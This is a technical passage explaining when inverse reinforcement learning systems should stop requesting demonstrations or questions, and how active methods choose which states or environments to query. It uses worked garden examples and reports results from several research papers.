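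normalised regret = (V_best − V_system) / (V_best − V_random).

Normalised regret is 0 for a perfect policy and 1 for a policy no better than random. Suppose a random walker in the garden is equally likely to go either way around the pond at every step. On average, the walker takes 15 steps to reach the gate and lands in the mud 2.5 times, which is worth 10 − 15 − 10 = −15. The best route is worth 5, so the gap is 20. Going right has a regret of 2, so its normalised regret is 2/20, or 10 percent. Doubling the rewards doubles both the regret and the gap, so the percentage stays the same.

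A percentage is easier to choose than an amount of reward, but what it means depends on how badly a random policy does. If the garden also contained a lava pit that a random policy often fell into, that policy would score far lower, and the same loss of 2 might count as a fraction of a percent.

### From samples to a bound

The system can't calculate the probability in the stopping condition exactly, because there are infinitely many possible reward functions. Instead, it draws samples from the posterior using Ramachandran and Amir's random walk. For each sampled reward function, it calculates the values of the best policy, its own policy and the random policy, and combines these into one normalised regret. A hundred samples give a hundred regrets, each measuring how much the system would lose if that sampled reward function were the true one.

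The system then estimates the *value-at-risk*, a measure from finance. At α = 0.95, this is the level that regret exceeds in only the worst 5 percent of cases. Regret is below the limit ε with at least 95 percent probability exactly when the value-at-risk is below ε, so the system only has to compare the value-at-risk with ε.

An obvious estimate is the 95th smallest of the 100 regrets, but it is usually too low. Each sample has a 95 percent chance of falling below the true value-at-risk. The 95th smallest sample is high enough only if at most 94 of the samples fall below it, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that as 38 percent. Moving up the sorted list raises the probability:

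| Sample used, out of 100 | Probability that it is at least the true value-at-risk |
|---|---|
| 95th smallest | 38% |
| 96th | 56% |
| 97th | 74% |
| 98th | 88% |
| 99th | 96% |
| 100th (largest) | 99% |

Trinh and colleagues require 95 percent confidence that their estimate is no lower than the true 95th percentile of regret. With 100 samples ranked from lowest to highest regret, they therefore use the 99th, a correction of four percentage points. With 1,000 samples, the 962nd is high enough, so the correction shrinks to just over one point. With fewer than 59 samples, even the largest regret doesn't give 95 percent confidence.

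This confidence level concerns sampling error, which more computing can reduce. It is separate from α, which concerns uncertainty about the person's goal that only more evidence can reduce. The correction also assumes that the samples are independent, but each step of a random walk starts from the previous one, so 100 neighbouring samples may contain less information than 100 independent ones.

Brown and Niekum had introduced the value-at-risk bound earlier, for unnormalised regret, in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They suggested that a hospital robot learning to lift patients could keep requesting demonstrations until the bound fell below an acceptable margin. In 200 random nine-by-nine grids, Syed and Schapire's formula would have required 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee the level that the value-at-risk bound reached after one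 demonstration.

The bound works for any policy, even one that didn't come from the demonstrations. Brown and Niekum used it to compare three policies in a driving simulator after a single demonstration, in which the driver changed lanes at random but never hit another car. They also calculated a simpler worst-case bound, which takes the largest difference between the policy's average and the demonstrator's on any one feature, such as time spent in a lane.

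| Policy | Collisions | Feature-matching bound | Value-at-risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature-matching bound ranks the safe policy last because that policy uses the lanes differently from the demonstrator. The value-at-risk bound ranks all three policies correctly because it accounts for which reward functions would make the demonstrator's moves sensible, and few of those put lane choice above avoiding a crash.

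### How well the test stopped

Trinh and colleagues first checked their bound on five-by-five grids with four types of square. Each demonstration was one action in one square. The bound was high after one or two demonstrations, as it should be, and close to zero after five or six. It was almost always above the true regret.

They then compared the test with two stopping rules adapted from supervised learning. The convergence rule stops when the system's policy has stayed the same for a set number of consecutive demonstrations. The other rule sets aside one demonstration in every few and stops when the policy learned from the rest matches every action in those set aside.

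Two of the four test environments, a grid and a road with traffic and off-road patches, had a finite number of situations. The other two, Lunar Lander and Lavaworld, were continuous. In Lavaworld, a robot has to reach a goal smoothly while avoiding a pit of lava. The simulated demonstrator started from random situations and gave the best action in the first two environments and a complete optimal path in the other two.

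The researchers scored each rule with F1, which combines two kinds of error. Let TP be the number of times a rule stops with regret below the limit, FP the number of times it stops with regret above the limit, and FN the number of times it keeps going although regret is already below the limit. Then

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

A rule that stops correctly 90 times, stops too early 6 times and carries on needlessly 4 times scores 90/95, or about 0.95. The score penalises stopping too early and stopping too late equally, so it suits games better than hospitals, where one error can do much more harm than the other.

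For regret limits from 10 to 50 percent, the value-at-risk test scored close to 1.00 in the grid and driving environments. It used at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations there than the held-out rule, which can't learn from the demonstrations it sets aside. The convergence rule needed fewer still, with a median difference of 12 percent, but its F1 was much lower. In the continuous environments, the value-at-risk test needed fewer demonstrations than either rule. The held-out rule's F1 did not differ significantly from the test's, so its main disadvantage was that it needed more data.

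### Why a settled policy is weak evidence

The convergence rule's low score reflects the common mistake of treating a result that has stopped changing as correct. A policy also stops changing when new demonstrations only repeat what earlier ones showed.

Suppose the system assigns a probability of 60 percent to goal D, under which the woman doesn't mind mud, and 40 percent to goal A, under which mud lowers her reward by 4. Its policy is to take the muddy route. It then watches her start three times from the middle of the top row, next to the gate, and each time she steps straight to the gate. This step is equally likely under both goals, so neither the policy nor the probabilities change. A convergence rule that waits for three unchanged policies stops here. Held-out demonstrations from the top row would also match the policy. But there is still a 40 percent chance that the policy has a normalised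 regret of 10 percent, so the value-at-risk test with a limit of 5 percent does not stop.

The value-at-risk test can also stop while the policy is still switching between several good options, because it only requires the current policy to have low regret. In the continuous environments, the convergence rule kept requesting data because many reward functions fitted the same demonstrations and the most probable one kept changing.

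Trinh and colleagues also gave the system deliberately unhelpful demonstrations, which repeated earlier ones or would have made sense in many different environments. The more ambiguous the demonstrations were, the more of them the system requested, whereas a system with a fixed quota would have requested the same number regardless.

### Mistakes, baselines and active queries

The test's decisions about when to stop were more than 95 percent accurate until about 30 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. False alarms, in which the system stopped although its regret was too high, grew faster but stayed under 5 percent until about 20 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. The system did not clearly request more or fewer demonstrations as the suboptimal share increased, so a user could not tell from the length of the session that the demonstrations were poor.

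When a robot already has a safe but mediocre policy, its owner may want to know when a new one is reliably better. Trinh and colleagues handled this case by replacing regret with the percentage improvement over the old policy's value. The system then needs a lower bound on improvement, so it uses the worst 5 percent of samples, which are now at the low end of the sorted list. F1 was 0.99 in the continuous environments for required improvements of 20, 40 and 60 percent. In the other two environments, it fell from 1.00 to 0.97 to 0.95 as the required improvement rose, because the cautious bound more often made the system continue when its policy was already good enough.

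The percentage improvement has the weakness, which normalised regret avoids, of changing when every policy's value rises by the same amount. If the old policy takes the muddy route, worth 3, and the new one takes the dry route, worth 5, the improvement is 67 percent. If the gate were worth 20 instead of 10, the routes would be worth 13 and 15, and the improvement would be 15 percent, although the woman's choices would be the same. The normalised regret of the muddy route is 10 percent in both cases, because the random walker also collects the extra 10.

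In another variant, the system chose to start the next demonstration in the situation where its regret had the highest value-at-risk. This reduced the share of situations it needed to see by about 13 percent, with no loss of accuracy.

The main drawback of all these tests is the amount of computation they require. After every demonstration, the system has to sample reward functions again and solve a planning problem for each one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) makes similar bounds practical for Atari games by first having a neural network learn the features of the reward, then inferring the reward from people's rankings of demonstrations.

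### Stopping when a question costs more than it tells

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proposed a different rule, for a robot that asks questions. The robot shows a person two possible paths, and the person picks the better one. The robot chooses the question with the largest expected information gain about the reward, minus the question's cost, and stops when even the best question has a negative score:

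max over questions Q of [I(Q) − c(Q)] < 0.

The cost c(Q) can represent the person's time, or how hard the question is to understand. The information gain I(Q) is measured in bits, and a reliable answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question provides one bit. I(Q) equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward. The second term is subtracted because people answer almost at random when the options seem about equally good, and the robot learns little from such answers.

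Bıyık and colleagues prove that it is optimal to stop exactly when the best score is negative. If the best score isn't negative, asking the question with that score doesn't lower the expected total. If it is negative, every question would provide less information than its cost. The answers to any list of further questions may overlap, so together they provide at most the sum of what each would provide if asked now, which is less than the list's total cost.

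This argument works for a list of questions fixed in advance, but a robot can choose its next question based on the last answer. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the woman has hay fever, and if she does, each of five flowers has an even chance of triggering it. Asking whether she has hay fever provides 0.47 bits of information, and asking about one flower provides 0.29. If each question carries a penalty of 0.5 bits, the rule makes the robot stop before asking anything. But a robot that asks about hay fever, and then about the flowers only if she has it, gains 0.97 bits on average for an average penalty of 0.75. The rule can therefore stop the robot too early when a rare answer would make several further questions worth asking.

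The same issue affects the choice of questions. The 2019 paper included a guarantee for a robot that always picks the best next question without looking further ahead. The extended version, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), omits the guarantee because information gain lacks the mathematical property needed when questions depend on earlier answers.

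Both papers tested the stopping rule with simulated people in four tasks: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a robot arm that reaches past an obstacle. Questions whose two options differed mainly in one feature had a lower cost because they are easier to interpret. The researchers set the general level of the cost by simulating 100 people and noting when the robot's estimates stopped getting closer to their true rewards. When they tested the rule on 100 new simulated people, it ended the questioning close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. A fixed cost per question gave similar results.

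These tests show that the rule works as designed once someone has set the cost. But setting the cost this way requires knowing people's true reward functions, which is possible only in a simulation. The tests also measured success as bits of information minus costs, not by how well the robot would then behave.

Having some penalty for asking questions does seem to matter in practice. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) studies web assistants that ask about a user's preferences before later tasks need them. When the researchers removed the penalty, the assistants asked 1.79 times as many questions, and their score fell significantly on a measure that penalizes questions.

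### Demonstrations first, questions second

Bıyık and colleagues also combined demonstrations with questions that ask a person to choose between two paths. Each choice provides at most one bit of information. A demonstration can provide much more, but the robot doesn't control what it reveals. Their system therefore uses demonstrations to form a rough posterior, then asks questions about what remains unclear.

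They prove that seeing demonstrations before asking questions provides at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration that the person gives without being prompted is the same whether it comes early or late, but a robot that has already seen it can avoid asking about what it already knows. This argument is sufficient for one question. For a series, the proof also assumes that picking the best next question each time leads to the best series, which isn't always true.

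In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, putting the demonstration first gave a consistent but small advantage. Having a demonstration at all mattered more, because without one the system needed 20 to 35 questions, depending on the task, to learn as much as it did from one demonstration and ten questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) builds on these separate roles for demonstrations and questions by aiming questions at the features that earlier evidence left underspecified. It also models a person who ignores some features when comparing two paths.

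More demonstrations did not always help. In the robot-arm task, starting with three was worse than starting with one, though still better than starting with none. Bıyık and colleagues explain that good demonstrations are harder to produce for the arm, so the extra ones made the system more confident in a less accurate reward, and it then had to use its questions to correct the error.

### Where the two rules disagree

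The value-at-risk test measures how much the system could lose by acting now, and the cost-based rule measures how much it could still learn. The two amounts can differ widely. Suppose the system knows that the woman dislikes mud but not how much. Mud costs her 4 under goal A and 8 under a new goal, E, and the goals are equally likely.

Going left is the best route under both goals, so its regret is certain to be zero and the value-at-risk test stops before the first demonstration. Under the cost-based rule, the system considers asking whether the woman would rather take one muddy step or six extra dry ones. She prefers the mud by 2 under A and the extra steps by 2 under E, so with β = 1 she gives the answer that fits her goal 88 percent of the time. The question provides 0.47 bits, so the system asks it if the threshold for asking is 0.1 bits. If she keeps giving the same answer, asking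 a second time provides 0.21 bits and a third time only 0.04, so the system stops after two.

Both questions waste her time if the system will only work in this garden. They are useful if it later works in a garden where avoiding the mud takes six extra steps, because acting on the wrong goal there has a regret of 2. The cost-based rule suits a system that needs the reward itself, perhaps for environments nobody has specified yet. If the later garden is known in advance, the system can calculate the value-at-risk for that garden instead.

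With different numbers, the two rules disagree in the opposite direction. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that she doesn't mind mud and a 10 percent chance that mud carries a penalty of 100 for her. Even a perfectly reliable answer would provide only 0.47 bits, so the cost-based rule stops if a question must provide at least 0.5 bits to be worth asking. A system that then follows the most probable goal takes the muddy route, with a 10 percent chance of losing 98. The value-at-risk test at α = 0.95 doesn't stop, because the normalised regret is 38 percent if she does mind mud. The number of bits would be the same if the penalty were 3 instead of 100, because information gain doesn't depend on how much she could lose.

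A system can sometimes reduce the risk without more evidence by changing its policy. *APRICOT* (2024), a method for household robots, stops asking questions once it finds a plan whose expected disadvantage, averaged over the candidate preferences, is below a threshold. In the last example, the expected disadvantage is 9.8 for the muddy route and 1.8 for the dry one, so with a threshold of 2 the robot would take the dry route and ask nothing. Brown and Niekum used the value-at-risk bound in a similar way. One demonstration had shown that red squares were worse than white ones but not how much worse, and the most probable reward function led to a policy that crossed the red squares. They adjusted the policy one square at a time to lower its value-at-risk until it avoided them.

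An average can look acceptable even when there is a small chance of disaster, and the value-at-risk at α = 0.95 stays the same no matter how bad the worst 5 percent of cases get. If her chance of losing 100 to mud were 4 percent instead of 10, the value-at-risk of the muddy route would be zero.

### Tests in which the model is right

Most of these results come from simulated people whose behaviour matches the system's model. Brown and Niekum, for example, drew each grid's true reward function at random from the range covered by their system's uniform prior. When the true reward function is drawn from the prior and the demonstrations from the assumed model, a correctly calculated 95 percent bound holds 95 percent of the time by construction. High accuracy then shows that the sampling and the code work, but not that the assumptions hold for people.

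In one of their experiments, the demonstrator took a random action 20 percent of the time, and the researchers varied the rationality coefficient β that the system assumed. For values above 1 and up to 10, the bound was highly accurate. At 50, it often fell below the true regret because the system treated the demonstrator's random actions as deliberate choices.

The same thing can happen in the garden. Suppose the system starts with even odds between A and D, the woman's goal is A, and her true β is 1. If the system also assumes that β is 1, it reaches 95 percent confidence once she has taken one route two more times than the other, and it settles on the wrong goal 1.8 percent of the time. If it assumes that β is 5, a single walk raises its confidence above 99.99 percent. She goes right by mistake on 12 percent of walks, so the system stops with the wrong goal 12 percent of the time. It cannot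 detect the error because its calculated regret is zero.

Trinh and colleagues' noise test is reassuring about occasional errors, which the Boltzmann model allows for, but it doesn't cover every way a person can depart from the model. Skalse and Abate, and Freedman and colleagues, showed that other departures can lead to badly wrong inferred rewards. Bıyık and colleagues say their approach is limited by how accurately it models the person.

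The list of reward features can also be wrong. Trinh and colleagues assume that the robot and the demonstrator use the same features. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) gives an example in which they don't. A woman pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance from her, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. The push also changes the arm's distance from the table, so the robot concludes that she wants it closer to the table. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot only calculates which of its hypotheses is most likely, not whether any of them is right.

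A poor fit to the data can be a warning sign, but not a reliable one. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) points out that a robot can mistake a missing feature for slight noise, especially when it has so many hypotheses that one fits almost anything. Collecting more data from more varied situations makes it less likely that a single wrong hypothesis will explain everything. A stopping rule works against this safeguard because it stops data collection as soon as the existing hypotheses agree.

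If the woman dislikes sun but all the system's candidate goals are about mud, a few walks in the first garden are enough for the system to pass the value-at-risk test. It would also pass the test for the garden with one muddy and one sunny route, even though its true regret there is 4. Simulations can't show how often this would happen with real people if the simulated demonstrators' goals are always on the system's list.

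## Simulations of systems that choose what to observe next

A system that needs more evidence must choose what to observe next, and this choice can matter more than the number of demonstrations. In *active IRL*, the system chooses the situation or environment for each demonstration.

Suppose the observer of the first garden can ask the woman to start from any square. She is equally likely to have goal A, which gives mud a penalty of 4, or goal D, which gives it none, and β = 1. The table shows how much information her first step would provide, on average, about which goal she has.

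| Starting square | Information from her first step |
|---|---|
| Bottom row, middle | 0.47 bits |
| Bottom row, left | 0.26 bits |
| Middle row, left | 0.05 bits |
| Top row, middle | 0.001 bits |

A step from the middle of the bottom row provides nearly nine times as much information as one from the left of the middle row. The bottom-middle square is the only one where the best first step is left under one goal and right under the other. An observer who only watches the walks she happens to take may see few that start there. Bajgar and colleagues add that the risky situations in which a system most needs to be reliable may be rare in everyday behaviour.

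Most active methods follow the same loop. The system updates its posterior, scores each available starting state, and asks for a demonstration from the highest-scoring one. The methods differ in how they calculate the score.

### Uncertainty about the demonstrator's choices

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced active IRL. Their system queries the state where the demonstrator's action probabilities are most uncertain. Each candidate reward function implies a probability for each action, so the posterior over reward functions gives a distribution of possible values for each probability. The system groups these values into ranges, such as 0 to 10 percent and 10 to 20 percent, and uses the entropy of the distribution across those ranges to measure uncertainty.

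Bajgar and colleagues point out that a system can know the best action and still be unsure of these probabilities. Suppose the woman's penalty for mud is 4 under goal A and 8 under goal E, and the goals are equally likely. She goes left with probability 0.881 under A and 0.998 under E. Left is the best route under both goals, but the score is 1 bit because the two probabilities fall into different ranges.

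In a larger garden, two paths also lead around a hedge. The system is 90 percent sure that she prefers the left-hand path by 2, and if it is wrong, she prefers the right-hand path by 2. The score there is only 0.47 bits, so the system asks about the mud, where no answer could improve its policy, instead of the hedge, where it has a 10 percent chance of losing 2.

Bajgar and colleagues' own numerical example is less convincing. The two probabilities that the system can't tell apart are both above 0.999. With ten ranges, as in their experiments, both values fall into the top range and the mistake disappears.

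### The starting state with the most to lose

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) scores each starting state by the value-at-risk of the current policy's regret from there. This score avoids the mistake about mud, because going left has no regret under A or E. The method did better than standard active IRL in grids, simulated driving and a table-setting task. Trinh and colleagues later used the same score in their variant with chosen starting states.

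Its weakness is that the regret from a state includes the policy's later mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues illustrate this with two choices in a row. At the first fork, one path gives a reward of 2 and the other −2. Both lead to a second fork, where one path gives 10 and the other −10. The system is given these amounts but not which path has which.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a policy that is wrong at both forks loses 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 when it starts at the first fork, and a policy that is wrong at the second fork loses 20 when it starts there. The value-at-risk at the 90 percent level is therefore higher at the first fork, so the system requests a demonstration there. If the demonstrator reliably shows one correct action, the expected regret, averaged over the two starting points, falls from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas a demonstration at the second fork would have reduced it to 1.

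This problem arises when the demonstrator shows only one action. If she kept walking past the first fork, she would also show the system what to do at the second. Bajgar and colleagues still consider Brown and colleagues' method a strong option, and it did well in their experiments.

### The jail

Cui and Niekum note another drawback of asking for single actions, which is that people are not used to working out the best action in a single situation without any context. Bajgar and colleagues say that a driver would find it more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to label unrelated snapshots.

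Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) designed a score for whole paths in *Trajectory-Based Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Learning from Demonstration*. For each state, the system calculates the *action entropy*, which is how uncertain it is about the demonstrator's next action. It then predicts the paths she might take from a starting state and adds up the action entropies along them:

score(s₀) = E[H(a | s₀) + H(a | s₁) + H(a | s₂) + …].

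A demonstrator's choices can be unpredictable either because the system does not know what she wants or because she does not care which action she takes.

Bajgar and colleagues built a grid with a "jail" in one corner, where an agent can try to move in four directions or stay put but never gets out. All five actions are therefore equally good under every reward function, and a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator takes each 20 percent of the time. Observing these actions reveals nothing about the reward, whereas observing the demonstrator's choice at a fork is informative if one of two paths is much better and the system is uncertain which.

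| | Jail | Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next action | 2.32 bits | 1 bit |
| Uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known | 2.32 bits | Almost 0 |
| Information gain about the reward | 0 | Almost 1 bit |

The action entropy of a state with five actions is at most 2.32 bits. Every step of a path that starts in jail has this maximum, so the jail gets the highest score. A demonstration from the jail leaves the posterior unchanged, so the jail gets the highest score again. In the experiments, the system chose to see a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Two systems that used information gain instead found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 versions of the grid.

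Lopes and colleagues' score doesn't have this problem, because each action in jail is known to have a 20 percent probability, so there is no spread of possible values. Action entropy also works poorly in grids without a jail. On random eight-by-eight grids, learning nearly stopped after about 50 questions because the system kept asking about states where several actions were almost equally good.

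### Asking what would change the policy

Bajgar and colleagues' own method scores a question by how much the answer would reveal about mistakes in the system's policy, which takes the action most likely to be best in each state. The system compares that action with every alternative under each reward function it has sampled from the posterior. In each comparison, it labels the action "correct" if the alternative is no better, "approximately correct" if the alternative is better by less than (1 − γ)ε, and "incorrect" if the alternative is better by at least that much.

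Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the policy goes left at the bottom of the first garden.

| Mud penalty | How much better right is than left | Label for going left |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (goal A) | −2 | Correct |
| 2 (goal B) | 0 | Correct |
| 1.95 | 0.05 | Approximately correct |
| 0 (goal D) | 2 | Incorrect |

The factor 1 − γ allows for mistakes that happen at every step. With discounting, a policy that loses less than (1 − γ)ε per step loses less than ε in total.

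The score, *PAC-EIG*, is the expected information gain about all the labels together. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", meaning that regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To estimate the score, the system simulates the paths that a demonstrator might take from a starting state under each sampled reward function. It then calculates how much more probable each path is given the labels than without them. Finding out whether the woman's penalty for mud is 4 or 2 wouldn't change any label, so it doesn't add to the score.

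Bajgar and colleagues give an example where seeking information about total regret, a seemingly simpler approach, fails. A safe action is worth 0. One of two other actions is worth 50 and the other −100, but the system is uncertain which is which. If it takes the safe action, its regret is certain to be 50. It has nothing left to learn about its regret, so it would never seek more information, even though the safe action is certainly a mistake. The labels avoid this problem because they compare the safe action with each alternative separately, and the result of each comparison is still uncertain.

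Without the middle label, two reward functions on either side of the threshold could have different labels, "acceptable" and "unacceptable", but predict almost the same behaviour. With it, a demonstrator for whom the action is correct behaves measurably differently from one for whom it is incorrect, and the proof of the guarantee depends on this difference.

### A guarantee and a much better result

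Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG eventually leads to a policy that meets the target. If no policy meets it yet, there must be a state where the current action has at least a δ/S chance of being incorrect, where S is the number of states. The same action also has at least a 1/A chance of being correct, where A is the number of actions, because the system chose the one most likely to be best. Watching the demonstrator in that state therefore provides at least a certain minimum of information. The system's initial uncertainty about the labels is finite, so it can't gain this minimum forever. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

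4 ln 3 · S²A³(A − 1)⁴ / (δ(1 − e^(−β(1 − γ)ε))²).

For a ten-by-ten grid with five actions, β = 4, a discount factor of 0.9, and ε and δ both equal to 0.1, the bound comes to about 9 trillion demonstrations. In the experiments on such grids, a version of the method met the target after 50 demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the bound is tight. Its practical value is that it guarantees the system won't get stuck the way it did with action entropy.

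The guarantee allows a separate reward for every action in every state, so it doesn't depend on a list of features. It does require finitely many states and actions, a known β and a known environment. Like a stopping test, it also depends on a good prior.

Melo and Lopes had already proved a bound on the number of samples for a different active method in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013). Bajgar and colleagues describe their own guarantee as the first of this kind for active IRL with a demonstrator who makes mistakes. For systems that don't know where actions lead, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents an algorithm that explores the environment and the demonstrator's policy at the same time.

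The version that succeeded after 50 demonstrations weights each possible mistake by how often the policy visits the state where it would occur. In those grids, every walk began from one of two squares, so large parts of the grid hardly mattered. The weighted version reached zero regret, while PAC-EIG without the weighting and Brown and colleagues' method did about equally well, both with higher regret. On eight-by-eight grids where a walk could begin anywhere, the weighting helped less, and Brown and colleagues' method roughly matched the information-based ones. Knowing which states the policy will visit therefore seems to matter at least as much as using information gain.

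### When the reward itself matters

Bajgar and colleagues also tested *Reward-EIG*, which scores a starting state by the expected information gain about the reward function.

The two scores agree when learning about the reward would also change the policy. If goals A and D are equally likely, the system can learn both what the woman wants and which way to go by seeing her step from the middle of the bottom row. The scores differ for goals A and E, where the penalty for mud is either 4 or 8. The same step provides 0.05 bits about the reward but nothing about the labels, because going left is correct under both goals. Asking about this step is therefore useful only if the system may need to know the size of the penalty elsewhere.

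The experiments showed the same pattern. When walks could begin anywhere, systems using either score did about equally well at learning the reward and at acting on it. When walks could begin on only two squares, the weighted version of PAC-EIG led to much lower regret than Reward-EIG, which led the system to ask about rewards that the policy would rarely or never encounter.

### Active questions in larger tasks

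All these scores depend on how uncertain the system is about the value of each action. Sampling methods can estimate this uncertainty in small grids, but one round of sampling took about five minutes on a ten-by-ten grid. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, published in August 2026, makes active questions practical in larger tasks. Bajgar and colleagues train a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs an estimate of the action's value, a margin of error, and a list of numbers that the system uses to calculate how errors in different values are related.

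These relations matter because behaviour reveals the differences between values but not the values themselves. If the woman goes left 88 percent of the time, an observer with β = 1 can infer that left is worth 2 more than right, but the values might be 5 and 3, or 105 and 103. Treating the errors in the two estimated values as independent would make it seem that either route might be better.

The system then derives the rewards, since an action's immediate reward is its value minus the discounted value of the best action afterwards.

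An active system also needs reliable margins of error. In 100 random grids, Bajgar and colleagues found that the new method's 90 percent intervals contained the true reward 90 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for those of AVRIL, an earlier fast method that keeps only a single estimate of each action's value. When each method used Reward-EIG to choose up to 30 starting states, the new one learned almost as well as a slow sampling method, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten.

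In Lunar Lander, where the state of the spacecraft varies continuously, the system began with one complete demonstration. It then chose starting situations from a list of 100 and saw ten steps from each. Landings were substantially better when it chose using Reward-EIG or the value-at-risk score of Brown and colleagues than when it chose at random.

The experiment did not include PAC-EIG, whose guarantee is proved only for finite numbers of states. The 100 situations also came from the expert's flights, so the system could pick the most informative moments of competent flights but could not ask what to do in trouble that a competent pilot never gets into.

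### Choosing the environment

In the first garden, the observer cannot learn from any starting square whether the woman minds mud or sun, so the system has to change the garden itself. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) allows for this by treating a question as the choice of any adjustable part of the environment, such as the starting state.

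Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret. For each available environment, the system finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its posterior. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where even this policy has the highest expected regret:

max over environments T of min over policies π of E[regret of π in T].

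In the first garden, going left has no regret whether the woman minds mud or sun, so the score is 0. In the second garden, one route is muddy and the other is sunny, so either choice has an expected regret of 2. The system therefore requests a demonstration in the second garden.

With this score, the system usually avoids impossible environments. If a wall blocks every route to the goal, all policies do about equally well, so the regret is close to zero. Uncertainty that doesn't affect the best policy in any available environment doesn't raise the score either. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that once the score is zero for the whole set of environments, a system that plans with the average reward under its posterior acts optimally in all of them, but they don't prove how many demonstrations it takes to reach zero.

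One test of the method used a maze with three goals and strips of lava, where the system could add or remove obstacles. It saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose. After three mazes, it had located all three goals and most of the lava. A system that watched demonstrations in the same maze all three times found only the nearest goal, since the demonstrator had no reason to visit the others. A third system, which placed obstacles at random, also failed to find all the goals, and some of its mazes had no way through.

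For larger tasks, Kleine Buening and colleagues used a faster, approximate method. They used a continuous maze and three simulated robots, and varied the robots' bodies and the gravity. Each system saw 50 demonstrations, then had to act in ten environments where it had never seen the demonstrator. In the table, 100 is the demonstrator's performance and 0 is a random policy's.

| Source of the system's behaviour | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
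|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward from chosen environments | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 |
| Reward from random environments | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 |
| Reward from one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 22 | −6 | −14 | 130 |

Rewards learned from several environments transferred better than those learned from one. Choosing the environments carefully helped in the maze and with Swimmer, but random environments did about as well with the other two robots. With Swimmer, copying the demonstrator's actions worked better than every method that inferred a reward, apparently because those actions still worked well when the robot's body and gravity changed.

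Seeing more demonstrations in one environment did not make up for a lack of variety. In the maze, a system that always watched the same layout did not improve significantly as it saw more demonstrations. The system that chose its layouts improved until it had seen about 25 demonstrations, then levelled off at about 65 percent of the demonstrator's performance.

### The parts of a reward that each environment reveals

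Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove how fast a system can learn if it chooses environments well. The environments share the same states and reward but differ in where actions lead. The system picks one per round, watches the demonstrator there, and tries to keep its worst-case regret across the environments low. It needs only sample paths from the demonstrator, whereas Amin and colleagues' halving search, which also relies on chosen tasks, needs the demonstrator's complete policy for each one.

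They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. In the garden, let m be the woman's penalty for mud and s her penalty for sun, and suppose the observer knows everything else about her reward. In the first garden, mud and sun share a square, so her choices depend only on m + s and stay the same if m rises by 1 and s falls by 1. In the second garden, her choices depend only on m − s.

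Villin and colleagues use the term *identifiable subspace* for the set of directions in which changing the weights affects behaviour in a given environment. In the first garden, this subspace is the line along which m and s rise together, and in the second, it is the line along which one rises as the other falls. An observer who watches her in both gardens can work out m and s separately.

An environment may also provide only a little information about a direction in weight space. Villin and colleagues measure this information by how strongly behaviour responds to a small change in the weights. For a choice between two routes with β = 1, the measure is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of taking one of them. It is 0.25 if the woman is indifferent but only 0.018 if she takes the same route 98.2 percent of the time, because a slightly different penalty would then hardly change her choices.

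A system that uses Villin and colleagues' score compares the information each environment would add with the information it already has, and scores the environment by the direction in which the proportional gain is largest. Suppose there are ten gardens, and in nine of them, all equally informative, mud and sun share a square. Only the tenth separates mud from sun. A system that visits the gardens in turn spends one walk in ten in the tenth garden. A system that uses the score treats the other nine as a single source and divides its walks equally between that source and the tenth garden, which gets 50 walks out of 100. The system that takes turns would need 500 walks to observe 50 in the tenth garden.

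### A warm-up phase and an active phase

The information an environment provides depends on the demonstrator's true reward, which the system can only estimate. Villin and colleagues therefore divide learning into two phases. During the *warm-up*, the system visits every environment in turn until its estimate of the reward is good enough to use in the score. In the *active phase*, it requests a demonstration in the environment with the highest estimated score, updates the estimate and repeats.

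They prove that after n demonstrations, if the warm-up took no more than half of them, the highest regret in the set is at most proportional to

d* · d_U / n,

apart from logarithmic factors. Here d_U is the number of independent directions that the environments identify between them, which is 2 for the ten gardens. The number d* is also based on d_U but allows for noise in the demonstrations. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. For a system that always takes turns, the bound has the number of environments in place of d_U, so ten gardens would count as 10 instead of 2.

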